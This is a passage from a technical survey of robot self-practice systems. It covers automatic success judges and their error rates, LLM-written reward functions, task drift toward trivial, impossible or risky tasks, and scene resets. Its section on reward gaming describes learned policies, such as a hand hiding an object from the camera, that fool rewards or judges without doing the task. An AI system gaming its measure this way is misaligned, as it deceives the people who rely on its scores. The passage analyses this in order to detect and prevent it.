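The SOAR team labelled 546 episodes by hand to test this judge. Its verdict was correct for 78.9% of them, with a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1.0. It accepted essentially every real success, but more than a third of the episodes it accepted were failures.

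Using one question for two tasks also lets one mistake cause another. Suppose the gripper drops the block beside the bowl, but CogVLM answers that the block is inside, so SOAR records a success. The next attempt starts from nearly the same image, so CogVLM may give the same answer, and SOAR then tells the arm to take the block out. The gripper closes on nothing. If CogVLM now correctly answers that the block is outside the bowl, SOAR records a second success, because the final image alone cannot show that the block was already there.

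RADAR also judges success from the final image, in three stages. A language model turns the command into a question, a VLM answers it, and another language model converts the answer into true or false. Wang and colleagues present this as an improvement on SOAR's "single-stage" evaluation, but SOAR's appendix describes the same three steps. Unlike SOAR's, RADAR's last model also receives the original task. It needs the task because RADAR's questions can offer alternatives, such as whether the red object is on the cloth or the table, and "on the table" is a success only if the robot was meant to put the object there.

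Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for their judge, although RADAR relies on it heavily. When the judge labels an attempt successful, RADAR stores the recording as a good example and the robot performs the reverse task to restore the scene. If the label were wrong, the robot would try to undo a task it had not completed.

FIND gives its VLM the instruction and two pictures from the same viewpoint, one from before the attempt and one from after, so the model can check what changed. The earlier picture matters because FIND's table has two cubes. If one is already in the bowl and the robot fails to add the other, the final picture still shows a cube in the bowl.

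Fang and colleagues tested the same five models on 100 such pairs against human labels. Accuracy ranged from 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which took 2.6 seconds per verdict on average. Every model scored higher here than at picking feasible tasks, but Claude Fable 5 and Gemini gained only one point each, which is too little to show a real difference. Fang and colleagues did not test the models on the final image alone, so it is unknown how much the first image helps.

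Tether provides the largest check of an automatic judge on real robot attempts. Its judge, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, receives left, right and wrist camera images from before and after each attempt. Liang and colleagues labelled all 1,946 attempts, counting an attempt as a success only if it left unrelated objects undisturbed. Against these labels, the judge's precision was 98.4% and its recall 89.6%. They cite earlier work in which ordinary VLMs tended to mark failures as successes, and suggest that the extra cameras and a model trained for robotics explain their better result.

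Liang and colleagues wanted high precision because false successes would contaminate the training data. As a result, they lost about one real success in ten, which at Tether's pace amounts to nearly three of its 26 hours of practice.

### Why the labels are worst on the hardest tasks

Precision depends on how often the robot succeeds as well as on the judge. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, R the judge's recall and F its false-positive rate (the share of failures that it accepts), then

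precision = R·s / (R·s + F·(1 − s)).

SOAR's three figures are enough to work out s and F. Because recall is 1.0, all the errors are failures that the judge accepted, and these make up 21.1% of the episodes. Precision is 0.63, so they are also 37% of the accepted episodes. The judge therefore accepted about 57% of all episodes, and the real success rate s is about 36%. The other 64% are failures, so F is 21.1/64, or about 33%.

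Suppose the same judge scores attempts at a task that succeeds 5% of the time, close to RT-2's rate in AutoRT's buildings. Of 1,000 attempts, it accepts all 50 successes and about 314 of the 950 failures, so its precision is 14% (50 of 364). Its estimate of the task's success rate would be 36%, so a rule like FIND's would give the task less practice than it needs.

The same calculation for Tether gives a false-positive rate of about 2%. The table shows the precision each judge would have at different success rates if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

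| Attempts that succeed | SOAR's judge | Tether's judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 99% |
| 36% | 63% | 96% |
| 20% | 43% | 92% |
| 5% | 14% | 70% |
| 1% | 3% | 31% |

Even with Tether's judge, most accepted episodes would be failures if the robot succeeded in only 1% of attempts. A perfect score on FIND's 100 pairs does not rule out a similar problem. If half of those pairs showed failures, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%, and at a 5% success rate about half of the accepted episodes would then be failures. FIND avoids such low success rates because its VLA already succeeded in 55% of attempts before practice began.

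The false-positive rate varies from task to task, including in SOAR. The judge accepted 10,018 of the 30,582 episodes in the full dataset, or 32.8%. A judge that accepted 33% of failures everywhere would have accepted about that share even if the robots had never succeeded. The hand-labelled sample must therefore have been harder for the judge than the rest.

Another SOAR experiment suggests why. A second policy, trained to follow language directly, did nothing meaningful with unfamiliar objects, and its recorded success rate over two hours was 0%. CogVLM can probably recognize failure easily when the arm never touches the block, but much less easily when the block lands on the rim of the bowl. If so, the 14% figure is too pessimistic for tasks where the robot misses completely, but could be about right for tasks where it nearly succeeds.

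A judge with high recall and poor precision is still useful as a first pass. In the example, a person who wanted clean labels could check only the 364 accepted episodes and skip the 636 rejected ones.

### Rewards written as code

A single verdict at the end of an attempt gives reinforcement learning little to work with, especially if nearly all the verdicts are 0. A written reward can give partial credit. For "put the cube into the bowl", a language model might write

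reward = −a − b + 10c,

where a is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube, b is the distance from the cube to the centre of the bowl, and c is 1 when b is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The policy earns more as the gripper nears the cube and as the cube nears the bowl, so it can learn from attempts that never finish the task.

The first well-known systems date from 2023. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), the language model sets the parameters of reward terms that people have written, and an optimiser searches for movements that score well. *Eureka* (2023) has the model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, write the whole function and improve it in a cycle:

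1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's variables, and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in simulation with each candidate.
3. A program measures how well each policy does the task and records how the parts of its reward changed during training.
4. The language model receives these results, revises the best candidate, and the cycle repeats.

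The records in the third step help the model find the faulty part of the reward. If the distance term barely changes during training, for example, the model can rescale or replace it.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on every task in one set of simulated benchmarks and on 15 of 20 dexterous-hand tasks in another. Eureka also outperformed Language to Rewards after its first round, when both had made the same number of reward queries. Many of its best rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so a person cannot judge a generated reward by its similarity to one they would have written.

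The third step needs a measure of task performance that does not come from the reward being tested. In Eureka, people supplied it. *CurricuLLM* (Ryu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the search ends up optimising for that particular measure, and that relying on people to supply it is a problem for tasks that exist only as a sentence. The tasks in a self-generated curriculum are all of this kind.

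CurricuLLM therefore replaces the measure with another language model call. The language model describes each practice stage using variables the simulator can report. For a humanoid robot learning to run, the first stage is to keep joints and height steady, and the next is to follow walking commands of up to 1 metre per second. The model then writes a few candidate reward functions for each stage, at most five in the experiments. After training, a model reads statistics from each policy's movements and picks the policy that best fits the description. It also receives the history of earlier stages, so that it can avoid policies that can no longer perform them.

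*Agentic skill discovery* (Zhao, Weber and Wermter, 2024) has the language model propose the tasks as well. For each task, the model writes both the reward function and a program that checks whether the policy has succeeded. The robot starts with no skills and adds those it learns to a library, so the model can then propose harder tasks.

If the model misunderstands a task, it can make the same mistake in the reward and in the success program, and the policy will pass the check without doing the intended task. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a separate VLM that inspects the learned behaviour. Because it uses images instead of the simulator's numbers, it may catch a mistake that both programs share.

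*SCALAR* (2026) applies the cycle to more than the reward. In a game, a language model proposes skills along with the conditions they require, their intended effects and their reward functions. *SCALAR* treats all of these as guesses and revises them using the results of training.

### What real scenes do not provide

The reward for the cube task depends on the positions of the gripper, the cube and the bowl at every step. A simulator stores the position and speed of every object, the angle of the drawer and which surfaces are touching, and a program can read them without error. With a real arm, software can calculate the gripper's position from the joint sensors, but it has to estimate the cube's position from camera images, and the gripper tends to hide the cube when the estimate matters most. Outside a simulator, there may be no usable way to measure friction, the tension in a cloth or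 the amount of coffee in a cup.

The search also requires many policies, because Eureka trains one for each candidate reward. This is practical in simulation, but on a real robot it would occupy the arm for a very long time and require someone to put the objects back.

CurricuLLM avoids both problems by learning in simulation and moving the finished policy to a real humanoid. This works well for walking, because the reward depends mostly on the robot's own body, which its sensors measure. It works much less well for a robot that practises with whatever lies on a table, since someone would first have to model those objects in the simulator.

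Later systems that practise on real hardware mostly do not use written rewards. FIND uses its judge's 0 or 1 as the entire reward. At 2.6 seconds per verdict, a VLM would need more than four minutes to score all 100 steps of a 20-second SOAR episode. One verdict is enough because FIND corrects a VLA that already succeeds about half the time.

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) train the robot's model on recorded demonstrations to predict, from an image and a goal, how many steps remain until the robot reaches the goal. The reward for each movement is how much this prediction falls. When the prediction drops below a very small number, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it. They found this more reliable than training the model to answer directly whether an attempt had succeeded.

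Suppose a model initially predicts that the robot needs 40 more steps to insert a peg. The prediction falls to 25 when the robot grasps the peg, rises to 50 when the peg slips, returns to 25 when the robot grasps it again, and reaches 0 when the robot inserts it. The rewards are 15, −25, 25 and 25, which add up to 40, the same total as if the robot had never dropped the peg. Ghasemipour and colleagues discount later rewards, so dropping the peg slightly lowers the total. The robot therefore cannot collect extra reward by repeatedly dropping and grasping the peg.

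The method needs a dataset of demonstrations, and its predictions for a newly invented task must generalize from other tasks. The published experiments include some tasks well outside the demonstrations. A person still watches the robots and can end an attempt manually.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cycle of writing, testing and revising code but drops the reward. Its agent writes programs that control the robot directly, runs them, examines what went wrong and repairs them, both in simulation and on real robots. This saves robot time because a failed run leads to a change in the program rather than a new round of reinforcement learning.

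### Satisfying the measure without doing the task

The example reward for the cube task contains a common mistake. Suppose a cube resting in the bowl is 2 centimetres from the bowl's centre. A robot that drops the cube in and moves its gripper 30 centimetres away receives −0.30 − 0.02 + 10 = 9.68 per step. A robot that holds the cube 4 centimetres above the centre and never lets go receives −0 − 0.04 + 10 = 9.96. Reinforcement learning will tend to find the second behaviour because its reward is higher. This is reward gaming, in which the policy gets a high score without doing what the reward's writer intended.

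If a success measure written by a person requires the cube to be in the bowl with the gripper open, Eureka's third step exposes the fault and the language model can rewrite the reward function. But if the same language model also wrote the success test and defined success as c = 1, the hovering cube passes. A VLM using one camera above the table may pass it too, since a cube held over a bowl can look much like a cube inside it.

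Both kinds of gaming have happened. In 2017 Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another, and part of the reward depended on the height of the upper brick's underside. The arm learned to turn the brick over, which raised its underside without stacking it. The same year, OpenAI described a simulated robot trained to grasp objects using the judgments of people who watched video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. People wrote the reward in the first case and judged the attempts in the second, but a language model can write a similarly flawed reward, and a VLM also has trouble judging depth from a single view.

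Ghasemipour and colleagues describe reward design in general as repeated training and patching to prevent unintended outcomes, which they consider unworkable by hand for robots that learn many tasks. When a language model invents the tasks, people may also not look at the results closely enough to notice that the reward needs patching.

Most of the false successes in SOAR's sample were probably not gaming in this sense. The policy that collected them had never trained on the judge's verdicts, so it could not have learned from them to produce scenes that CogVLM misread. The risk grows once training rewards whatever the judge accepts, because behaviours that the judge wrongly accepts then become more frequent.

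FIND is exposed to this risk. Fang and colleagues compared the judge's success rate during practice with the success rate in separate test attempts that people scored. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the judge's rate should have risen above the human one. At the end, the success rate was 70.4% by the judge's scoring and 71.9% by people's. The comparison is not exact because the two sets of attempts had different starting scenes, but it makes it unlikely that the policy often fooled the judge over this amount of practice. It probably helped that the judge was very accurate on these tasks and that FIND's small network can make only limited changes to the VLA's movements.

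Tether gives its policy less opportunity to game the judge, because the arm adapts recorded human movements to the current scene and practice affects only which recordings it tends to choose. A new way of fooling the judge can still arise by accident, but the system does not keep adjusting its movements towards what the judge accepts.

Ghasemipour and colleagues keep the model that predicts the remaining steps fixed while the policy learns, so the policy cannot change how it is scored. The policy can still drift towards images for which the model predicts too few steps. The safest check is the one in FIND, where people regularly score a fresh sample of attempts and compare their scores with the automatic judge's.

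### Why goal images tolerate wrong labels

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the policy learns from it. SOAR illustrates this with a robot that fails to open a drawer while the judge reports success. Language-conditioned imitation learning would store the episode as an example of "open the drawer", and the policy would learn to respond to that instruction with the failed motion, such as sliding the gripper past the handle.

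SOAR's policy never receives the instruction. It works only from goal images that the image-editing model generates. In training, the goal is instead an image from up to 12 steps later in the same episode, so the recorded movement did lead to it. In the drawer example, the policy learns to move left to get the gripper from in front of the handle to the left of it, which is correct whatever the judge concluded. The image-editing model, which links words to images, does not train on the new data, so it cannot learn the judge's mistake.

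The SOAR paper is slightly inconsistent about how it uses the judge's verdicts. It says that the policy trains only on episodes the judge accepted, but elsewhere that SOAR does not use the judge's labels. An appendix resolves this by explaining that the verdicts are used to select which episodes enter the training data, but are not part of what the policy learns from each episode. A false success therefore means the policy spends some training time on less useful movements, but it does not learn anything false.

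Goal images reduce the harm from wrong labels, but they cannot make up for missing successes. If every accepted drawer episode is a failure, no recording shows the drawer opening, so the policy cannot learn to open it, no matter how well it learns to reach the places the gripper went.

SOAR's comparison with a policy that learns from language only partly supports the argument. On six tasks, adding data from other scenes raised the goal-image policy's average success rate from 58% to 65%, while the language policy's fell from 32% to 28%. That fall is too small to mean much, about two attempts in 60 if each task had ten trials. The language policy also started at a disadvantage because it could not connect unfamiliar object names to what the camera showed. Training it on hand-corrected labels would have been a cleaner test of how much of the gap came from the judge's mistakes, but SOAR did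 not do this.

Training with goal images could also use episodes that the judge rejected, because the training target does not depend on the verdict. SOAR's published dataset contains 20,564 rejected episodes, about two-thirds of the total. The team left them out of training to focus on task-relevant movements, but suggests that including them could improve the policy further.

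## How self-chosen tasks become trivial, repetitive or risky

When a system chooses its own practice tasks for months, small biases in its choices add up. Practice can drift towards tasks that are easy and similar, that the robot can never do, or that could hurt someone. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Easy and familiar tasks

AutoRT's data skews towards easy tasks. The episode counts and success rates of its three policies imply roughly 15,400 successful scripted picks, 2,500 successful human demonstrations and 44 successes by RT-2, so about six in seven recorded successes show the same picking motion.

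Ahn and colleagues set how often each policy ran mainly by how many robots one person was supervising, so the mix was unplanned. The person's time limited teleoperation, and the scripted policy, which needs no operator, filled most of the remaining robot time. Running RT-2 less often because of its failures made sense for collecting usable recordings, but it gave the only learned policy the least practice. A rule like FIND's would have favored running RT-2 more often.

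Episode counts probably overstate the imbalance, since a demonstration is likely to take longer than a pick. The picks also did not displace human data. Teleoperation produced slightly more data than one person steering one robot would, because a robot could drive to a new scene instead of waiting for someone to reset the old one. The imbalance matters most to a team that trains on all the episodes without reweighting them.

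The language model's proposals were also simple. In all five examples that Ahn and colleagues print for the table with plants, where the model had no human command, it proposed only moving something already on the table. In another scene, it proposed moving a toy from the table to the desk and, two lines later, from the desk to the table.

Ruling out simple tasks in the prompt did not reliably prevent them. Ahn and colleagues' teleoperation prompt excludes plain pick and place, yet 17 of the 20 sample tasks they print for it are to pick something up, put it somewhere or move it. One of these, "move orange near paper", repeats a worked example from the filter's prompt word for word. The samples are there to compare two VLMs, so they give only a rough indication of how creative the prompt's output was.

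The nearest measurements come from self-play in text, where one language model writes questions or puzzles and another, often a copy of it, learns to solve them. This work involves no robots, so it is only an analogy. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) asked four current models for 1,000 questions each, without examples, and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had about 12. An existing pool of only 175 instructions had 20, and a prompt that drew on that whole pool produced a set with about 29. This is the text finding closest to AutoRT, because in both cases the models were prompted but not trained as proposers.

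Yu and colleagues also argue that a proposer tends to return to tasks the solver has already mastered, which produces high pass rates and little learning. In their example, two small mathematics models improved over three rounds of self-training, from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6, and then stalled or got worse. They attribute the stall to errors accumulating in the self-generated answers, so the example is weak evidence for their claim about easy tasks.

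Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, measured the drift towards easy tasks more directly. They trained a proposer to write tool-use tasks for a solver and rewarded it most for tasks that the solver got right half the time. Without guidance, the accepted tasks drifted to ones that the solver got right 70% of the time, and covered a narrow range of topics. When the proposer worked partly from a growing library of task patterns, each with instructions, examples and checks, the solver's success rate on tasks based on those patterns stayed near 57%. The solver that trained with the library scored 66.7% on tool-use tests, compared with 64.1% for unguided self-play and 60.2% before training. Keeping the difficulty estimates up to date mattered about as much as the library, since freezing the solver that supplied them lowered the score by 3.0 points.

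### Memory, novelty rewards and judges

IVE and RoboGene counter repetition by recording past arrangements or skills, and both gained variety from it.

The RATS log shows a limit of this remedy. In the eleven consecutive tasks that Zhang and colleagues print, RATS chose to lift something seven times: a lever, a sandal, a yellow button, a toothpaste tube, a clothes iron, a videocassette and finally a tissue box. RATS's prompt and novelty score discourage only repeated pairs of object and skill, so lifting a new object counts as a new task. The simulator supports few kinds of action, which explains some of the repetition, but also counting attempts per skill would have lowered the score of another lift.

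A proposer that learns from rewards can stop inventing new tasks. In a theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a new one. Its reward was higher when the solver would learn more similar things from the two theorems. Repeating the old theorem is an easy way to get a high reward, and by the 75th round 96% of the proposer's theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed.

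The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct words the two theorems share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Copies then stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. Compared with a reward for difficulty, a reward for novelty alone led the solver to prove about 8 fewer theorems on average, while the combined reward led it to prove about 14 more. Each figure comes from a single run on 3,323 theorems, so the differences may not repeat.

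Measuring novelty by word overlap would work badly for robot tasks. "Put the cube in the bowl" and "place the block in the dish" share only two of their eight distinct words, so the second would score 0.75 for novelty even though the arm makes the same movement.

A language model could instead judge whether a proposed task is interesting. None of the robot studies described so far tested such a judge separately, and evidence from judging text suggests that it would need detailed instructions. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. The models preferred the right answer 36% to 54% of the time without written criteria and 64% to 84% of the time with them. The criteria for a robot's tasks might include whether the robot has used the same skill on the same kind of object before, which would make the judge similar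 to the counting formulas.

### Tasks the robot can never do

Favouring tasks the robot often fails, as FIND does, avoids trivial practice but gives the most practice to impossible tasks. The robot in the earlier example has success rates of 0.9 for the drawer, 0.6 for the cube and 0.2 for the mug, so the three tasks' weights add up to 1.3. Suppose the VLM also keeps marking an impossible task as feasible, such as putting the mug on a shelf just out of reach. The robot never succeeds at it, so its weight is 1 and it gets about 43% of the practice. In a run of 456 episodes, like FIND's, that would be almost 200 episodes.

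The impossible task's share of practice grows as the robot improves. Once the robot succeeds at the other three tasks 95%, 90% and 80% of the time, the impossible one takes up 74% of the practice.

The table shows how much practice the same impossible task would get in the long run under different rules, if all four tasks always look feasible and the success rates stay fixed. The last column assumes a judge about as lenient as SOAR's, which accepts every success and a third of all failures. The rule in the bottom row draws tasks in proportion to RATS's difficulty score, 4r(1 − r), so that it can be compared with the other rules.

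| Rule for choosing | Accurate judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| At random (AutoRT) | 25% | 25% |
| Fewest attempts (SOAR) | 25% | 25% |
| Fewest successes (Tether) | About 100% | 40% |
| Lowest success rate (FIND) | 43% | 43% |
| Middling success rate (as in RATS) | 0% | 30% |

Equal leniency across tasks doesn't change the shares that FIND's rule assigns, because it shrinks every task's apparent failure rate by a third. The weights become 0.07, 0.27, 0.53 and 0.67, and the impossible task still has 43% of the total. If the judge were lenient only about that task, its share would fall to 34%. If the judge accepted every attempt at it, perhaps because one camera cannot show whether the mug is on the shelf or in front of it, the task would appear mastered and nearly drop out of practice. In both cases the policy would receive rewards for failed attempts.

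Favoring tasks with middling success rates rules out practice on an impossible task only if the judge doesn't count failures as successes. If the judge passes a third of failures, the impossible task looks like one the robot is starting to learn. RATS always picks the highest-scoring task, which with this judge would be the mug (1.00), but the impossible task scores nearly as high (0.89).

RATS estimates a task's difficulty from the skills involved, so it would assign lifting a cupboard the success rate recorded for lifting, which was middling in the tissue-box round. Even a task with no matching skill gets a default success rate of 5%, which gives it a score of 0.19 instead of zero.

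Huang and colleagues describe a similar weakness in text self-play. A natural reward for the proposer is 1 − 2|v − 0.5|, where v is the solver's success rate, and like RATS's score it peaks at 50%. They warn that a proposer trained on this reward alone often writes ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only look difficult. For example, if a puzzle has two right answers but the answer key accepts only one, a competent solver passes about half the time. Similarly, if a judge's verdict on a robot task such as "tidy the napkin" is close to a coin toss, the task will keep looking ideally difficult however much the robot practises it.

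Their remedy is a validity gate, which sets the reward to zero unless the task passes three checks. The task must have the right format, it must meet the requirements of its pattern, and the proposer's answer must match the current solver's majority answer over several attempts (ten in the tool-use experiments). The main experiments switch off other parts of the system but not the gate, so its separate contribution is unknown. The majority check also rejects sound tasks that most attempts get wrong, which may be part of the reason the surviving unguided tasks were easy.

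RATS also screens proposed tasks. In one of its simulators, it offers the proposer only objects that are visible and within reach, which excluded a toilet in the tissue-box round. In the other, a program builds the proposed scene from two starting points and checks that it loads, that the goal can register as met or unmet, and that objects do not badly overlap. A rejected task goes back to the proposer without using up an attempt. These checks can be inconsistent. In the tissue-box round, RATS rejected picking up the cloth as unsupported but allowed putting the cloth in the drawer, although the robot would presumably have to pick it up first.

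On a real table, a program cannot rebuild the scene to test a task, so the robot's own failures are the main evidence, and they do not show whether a task is impossible or only hard. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. RATS retires a skill if it has worked no more than 20% of the time after at least ten uses. The same threshold would retire the mug task, even though reinforcement learning might still improve the robot's success at it. Capping each task's share of practice, or asking a human for help after a long run of failures, would limit wasted practice without discarding hard tasks.

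Fang and colleagues largely avoided the problem by choosing tasks that their VLA could already do some of the time. It could still occur temporarily if the mug lands in an awkward pose and the VLM keeps marking it as ready to hang, because each failure lowers the task's success rate and makes the robot more likely to try again.

### Whether asking for novelty invites danger

All 14 unsuitable tasks that got past AutoRT's filter came from the teleoperation prompt, which includes a request for creative motions. Ahn and colleagues attribute the errors to forcing these proposals to stay highly diverse.

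The paper does not report how many of the 259 audited proposals came from the teleoperation prompt, but the total allows a rough estimate. If the model always returned the number of tasks requested (three for the script and ten otherwise), about 10 of the 64 scenes used a ten-task prompt, so at most about 100 proposals were for teleoperation. In that case, at least 14% of the teleoperation proposals were unsuitable and got past the filter, compared with none of the other 160 or so, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

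The request for creativity is only one possible cause. The other prompts limit the model to a few verbs, and a task like "pick apple" is unlikely to be a bad idea, whereas the teleoperation prompt accepts any sentence. The filter may also contribute, because its prompt describes teleoperation as asking a human for help, which could lead it to put doubtful tasks in that category. Dexterous tasks also often need two hands, so many of the 14 may have been harmless but impossible for one arm.

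AutoRT's test of its constitution does not show how the request for creative motions affected the proposed tasks, because the prompts with and without the rules both included that request.

A better test would use the same scenes and the same free-form prompt, with and without the request for creativity, and with and without the rules. People who did not know which prompt had produced a task would label danger and infeasibility separately. Detecting a doubling of the unsafe share from 6% to 12% would take about 360 proposals per version, which is more than AutoRT's whole audit. The test would need even more proposals because tasks from the same scene resemble each other.

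There is reason to expect some effect over a long run, because a novelty score like that of RATS is highest for whatever the robot has never tried. Suppose a robot in a real kitchen used this score and its screening always refused tasks with the knife. The robot would never attempt those tasks, so the knife's novelty would stay at 1 while that of the cups and bowls fell. The longer the robot practised, the more the score would favour the knife. If the screening missed 5% of such tasks and its errors were independent, a knife task proposed in each of 50 rounds would have a 92% chance of getting through at least once. A language model's errors are not independent, but a proposer that keeps rewording its tasks gives the screening model a slightly different question each time.

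RATS's formula has no term for danger, which is harmless in simulation. One of the ten tasks in its log was to lift the clothes iron "and see what happens", which AutoRT's rule against electrical objects would have forbidden.

Novelty scores can also influence how people arrange scenes. In a small pilot by Ahn and colleagues, the robot announced after each episode how visually unusual it had been, and the supervisor rearranged the scene to raise the score. The resulting scenes had crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects on top of chairs. Ahn and colleagues count this as a benefit because it varies the data, but an object on a chair is easier to knock to the floor.

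Counting each refusal as an attempt would remove the bonus for forbidden objects, since after 15 refusals the knife would score 0.25, the same as a well-used cup. The proposer's prompt could also list the objects already rejected in screening. Both changes would be easy to make, but neither has been tested in published work on these systems. AutoRT could accept the risk of its creative prompt because a person read each of those tasks before steering the robot. PlayWorld sends its varied instructions to a VLA, sometimes overnight with nobody supervising, so its safety depends heavily on what people have left within the arm's reach.

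## What happens to the scene over hours of unattended practice

In most robot experiments, a person puts the objects back after every attempt. During unattended practice nobody does, so each attempt starts from the scene the last one left, and the effects of a mistake remain until the robot happens to correct them.

Suppose FIND's arm drops the mug while trying to hang it, and the mug lands in a pose the gripper cannot grasp. The robot can no longer practise hanging the mug or taking it off the tree, so it has lost two of its eight tasks. Later a failed stack wedges the two cubes together against the bowl, with no room for the gripper's fingers. This rules out four more tasks, because stacking, unstacking and moving a cube into or out of the bowl all need a free cube. Without help, the arm may spend the rest of the night opening and closing the drawer. Both failures were minor, but with fewer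 tasks left the arm also has fewer chances to knock the objects free by accident.

### Thirty rescues in six hours

Fang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how often a person has to restore the scene. In a six-hour run of 456 episodes, which they call representative, this happened 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in a bad pose, in seven the objects were hard to separate, and in two an object was out of the arm's reach. The longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes.

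The robot needed a recovery about once every 15 episodes, or every 12 minutes. If each episode had the same independent chance of needing one, the chance of completing 100 episodes (about 80 minutes) without help would be (426/456)^100, or roughly 0.1%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, since one tangle might lead to another. The 48-minute stretch is still consistent with it, because 30 recoveries at random moments in six hours would leave a longest gap of about 47 minutes on average. But this is one number from one run, and a person tidied the table each time, so damage had little chance to build up as it might with nobody there.

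The count also depends on when someone decides to intervene. Fang and colleagues counted a recovery only if practice could not continue without it. But the arm could nearly always open or close the drawer in their scene, so a fallen mug alone should not have stopped practice altogether. They presumably stepped in when the practice had become too poor to be worth continuing, and another team might have set a different threshold.

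Liang and colleagues had to help their robot, Tether, far less often.

| System | Practice on real robots | Human recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| FIND | One 6-hour run, 456 episodes | 30, or one every 12 minutes |
| Tether | About 26 hours in four sessions, 1,946 attempts | 5, or one every 5.2 hours |
| SOAR | About 120 robot-hours on five arms | No count given |
| PlayWorld | 30 hours, in runs of up to 8 hours | Occasional, no count given |
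| RADAR | Demonstrations of single skills, no hours given | No count given |

Four of Tether's five recoveries were for a bowl that had fallen from the shelf and landed upside down. One arm can hardly turn the bowl over, because that takes two separate points of contact. The fifth was for the toy pineapple, which the arm had pushed too far back into the shelf. This happened many times, but the other cases resolved themselves.

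Tether's rate of recoveries per attempt is about a twenty-fifth of FIND's, but Tether had easier conditions. Its objects were a soft toy and a bowl, while FIND's robot had to hang a mug on a small tree. In earlier rounds of play, Tether's arm had also hit the furniture and objects had fallen on the floor, and Liang and colleagues fixed both problems before the 26 hours began.

The five recoveries took about a minute of human time altogether, but the interruptions are that short only if someone is nearby. At night an upside-down bowl can waste hours. The arm could still move the pineapple between the table and the shelf, but Tether nearly always aims for the task with the fewest successes, so it would soon keep returning to the bowl. At Tether's average rate, about one eight-hour night in five would pass without a recovery, and the arm would work for about four hours on average before needing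 one, compared with 12 minutes at FIND's rate.

Yin and colleagues describe human involvement in PlayWorld's runs of up to eight hours only as "occasional monitoring and scene resets". Without a log of those resets, we cannot tell whether the scene stayed usable all night or whether the robot gradually lost access to objects.

### Keeping the next task possible

Pairs of opposite tasks, such as putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, restore the scene only when the tasks succeed. If the robot drops the cube behind a drawer, it can do neither.

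Liang and colleagues therefore designed Tether's six tasks to account for failures as well as successes. They assume that after any attempt the pineapple will be on the table, on the shelf or in the bowl, and the bowl will be on the table or the shelf. The robot can do at least one of the six tasks from each combination. If the pineapple falls short of the shelf, for example, it lands on the table, and the robot can pick it up from there.

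This scheme records an object's location but not its orientation. It treats an upside-down bowl on the table as one the robot should be able to move to the shelf, even though the gripper cannot hold it. FIND had the same weakness, since 21 of its 30 recoveries were for bad poses.

Tether also varies its movements, in part to avoid getting stuck. For each attempt, it narrows the ten human demonstrations of the task to a few, then adapts the one that best matches the scene. An arm that always started from the same demonstration could repeat the same failure indefinitely. The robot twice righted an upside-down bowl by squeezing it against the shelf, though Liang and colleagues attribute this to luck.

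SOAR picks its next task from the changed table without trying to restore anything, and chooses at random if its VLM finds no feasible task. It bases each goal picture on the current camera view, so a carrot that the arm has knocked aside appears in its new place, and the robot need not put it back before continuing.

Fang and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that restoring objects from all the states that failures leave them in can be harder than the original task, so a robot that could reset any scene would already have much of the skill it is practising to acquire. Most of their recoveries were from states that were rare in the VLA's training data, which supports this argument.

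SOAR collected more than 30,000 episodes without scheduled resets, so Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that, without a reset, continuous collection breaks down as soon as the robot has altered its surroundings. Their own system, RADAR, plans the reset at the same time as the task and undoes the steps in reverse order. If the plan is to push a yellow block into a white area and then stack a red block, the reset first puts the red block back on the table and then pushes the yellow one out. The order matters because a later step may prevent the robot from undoing an earlier one. If the robot puts a cube in a box and closes it, for example, it has to open the box before it can take the cube out.

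What RADAR does next depends on the outcome:

- If the task and the reset both succeed, it saves both recordings and repeats the same task without planning again.
- If the task succeeds but the reset fails, it saves the recording of the task and plans something new from the altered scene.
- If the task itself fails, it discards the recording and plans again.

After a failure, then, RADAR does what SOAR does all the time, and it can get stuck in the same way.

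Full cycles are also less reliable than single tasks because both the task and its reset have to succeed. Wang and colleagues write the combined success rate as approximately the product of the two. In their closest test of a cycle, a simulated robot closed a box and then opened it, succeeding in nine of ten trials. At 90% per cycle, ten cycles in a row would succeed about 35% of the time. Pushing and stacking blocks, with no reset included, succeeded in only four of ten trials. The simulator restored the scene between all these trials, so the results do not measure the planned reset, and Wang and colleagues report no success rates for their tests on a real arm. They call fully reliable resetting an open challenge.

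### Barriers, tape and fresh objects

SOAR's plexiglass barriers and similar ones around Tether's workspace keep objects from falling off during long runs, but they don't help when an object gets stuck in a corner. SOAR's barriers also changed how every scene looked to its policy, which had never seen plexiglass in its earlier training data.

PlayWorld uses a square of tape to decide when the robot should retrieve stray objects. It prompts the VLM to check first whether any object lies outside the square, and to propose an ordinary task only when everything is inside. This lets the robot retrieve an object while the arm can still reach it. But the VLM is also prompted to ignore anything that is not on the table, so if an object falls to the floor, the robot continues practicing with the remaining objects without alerting anyone.

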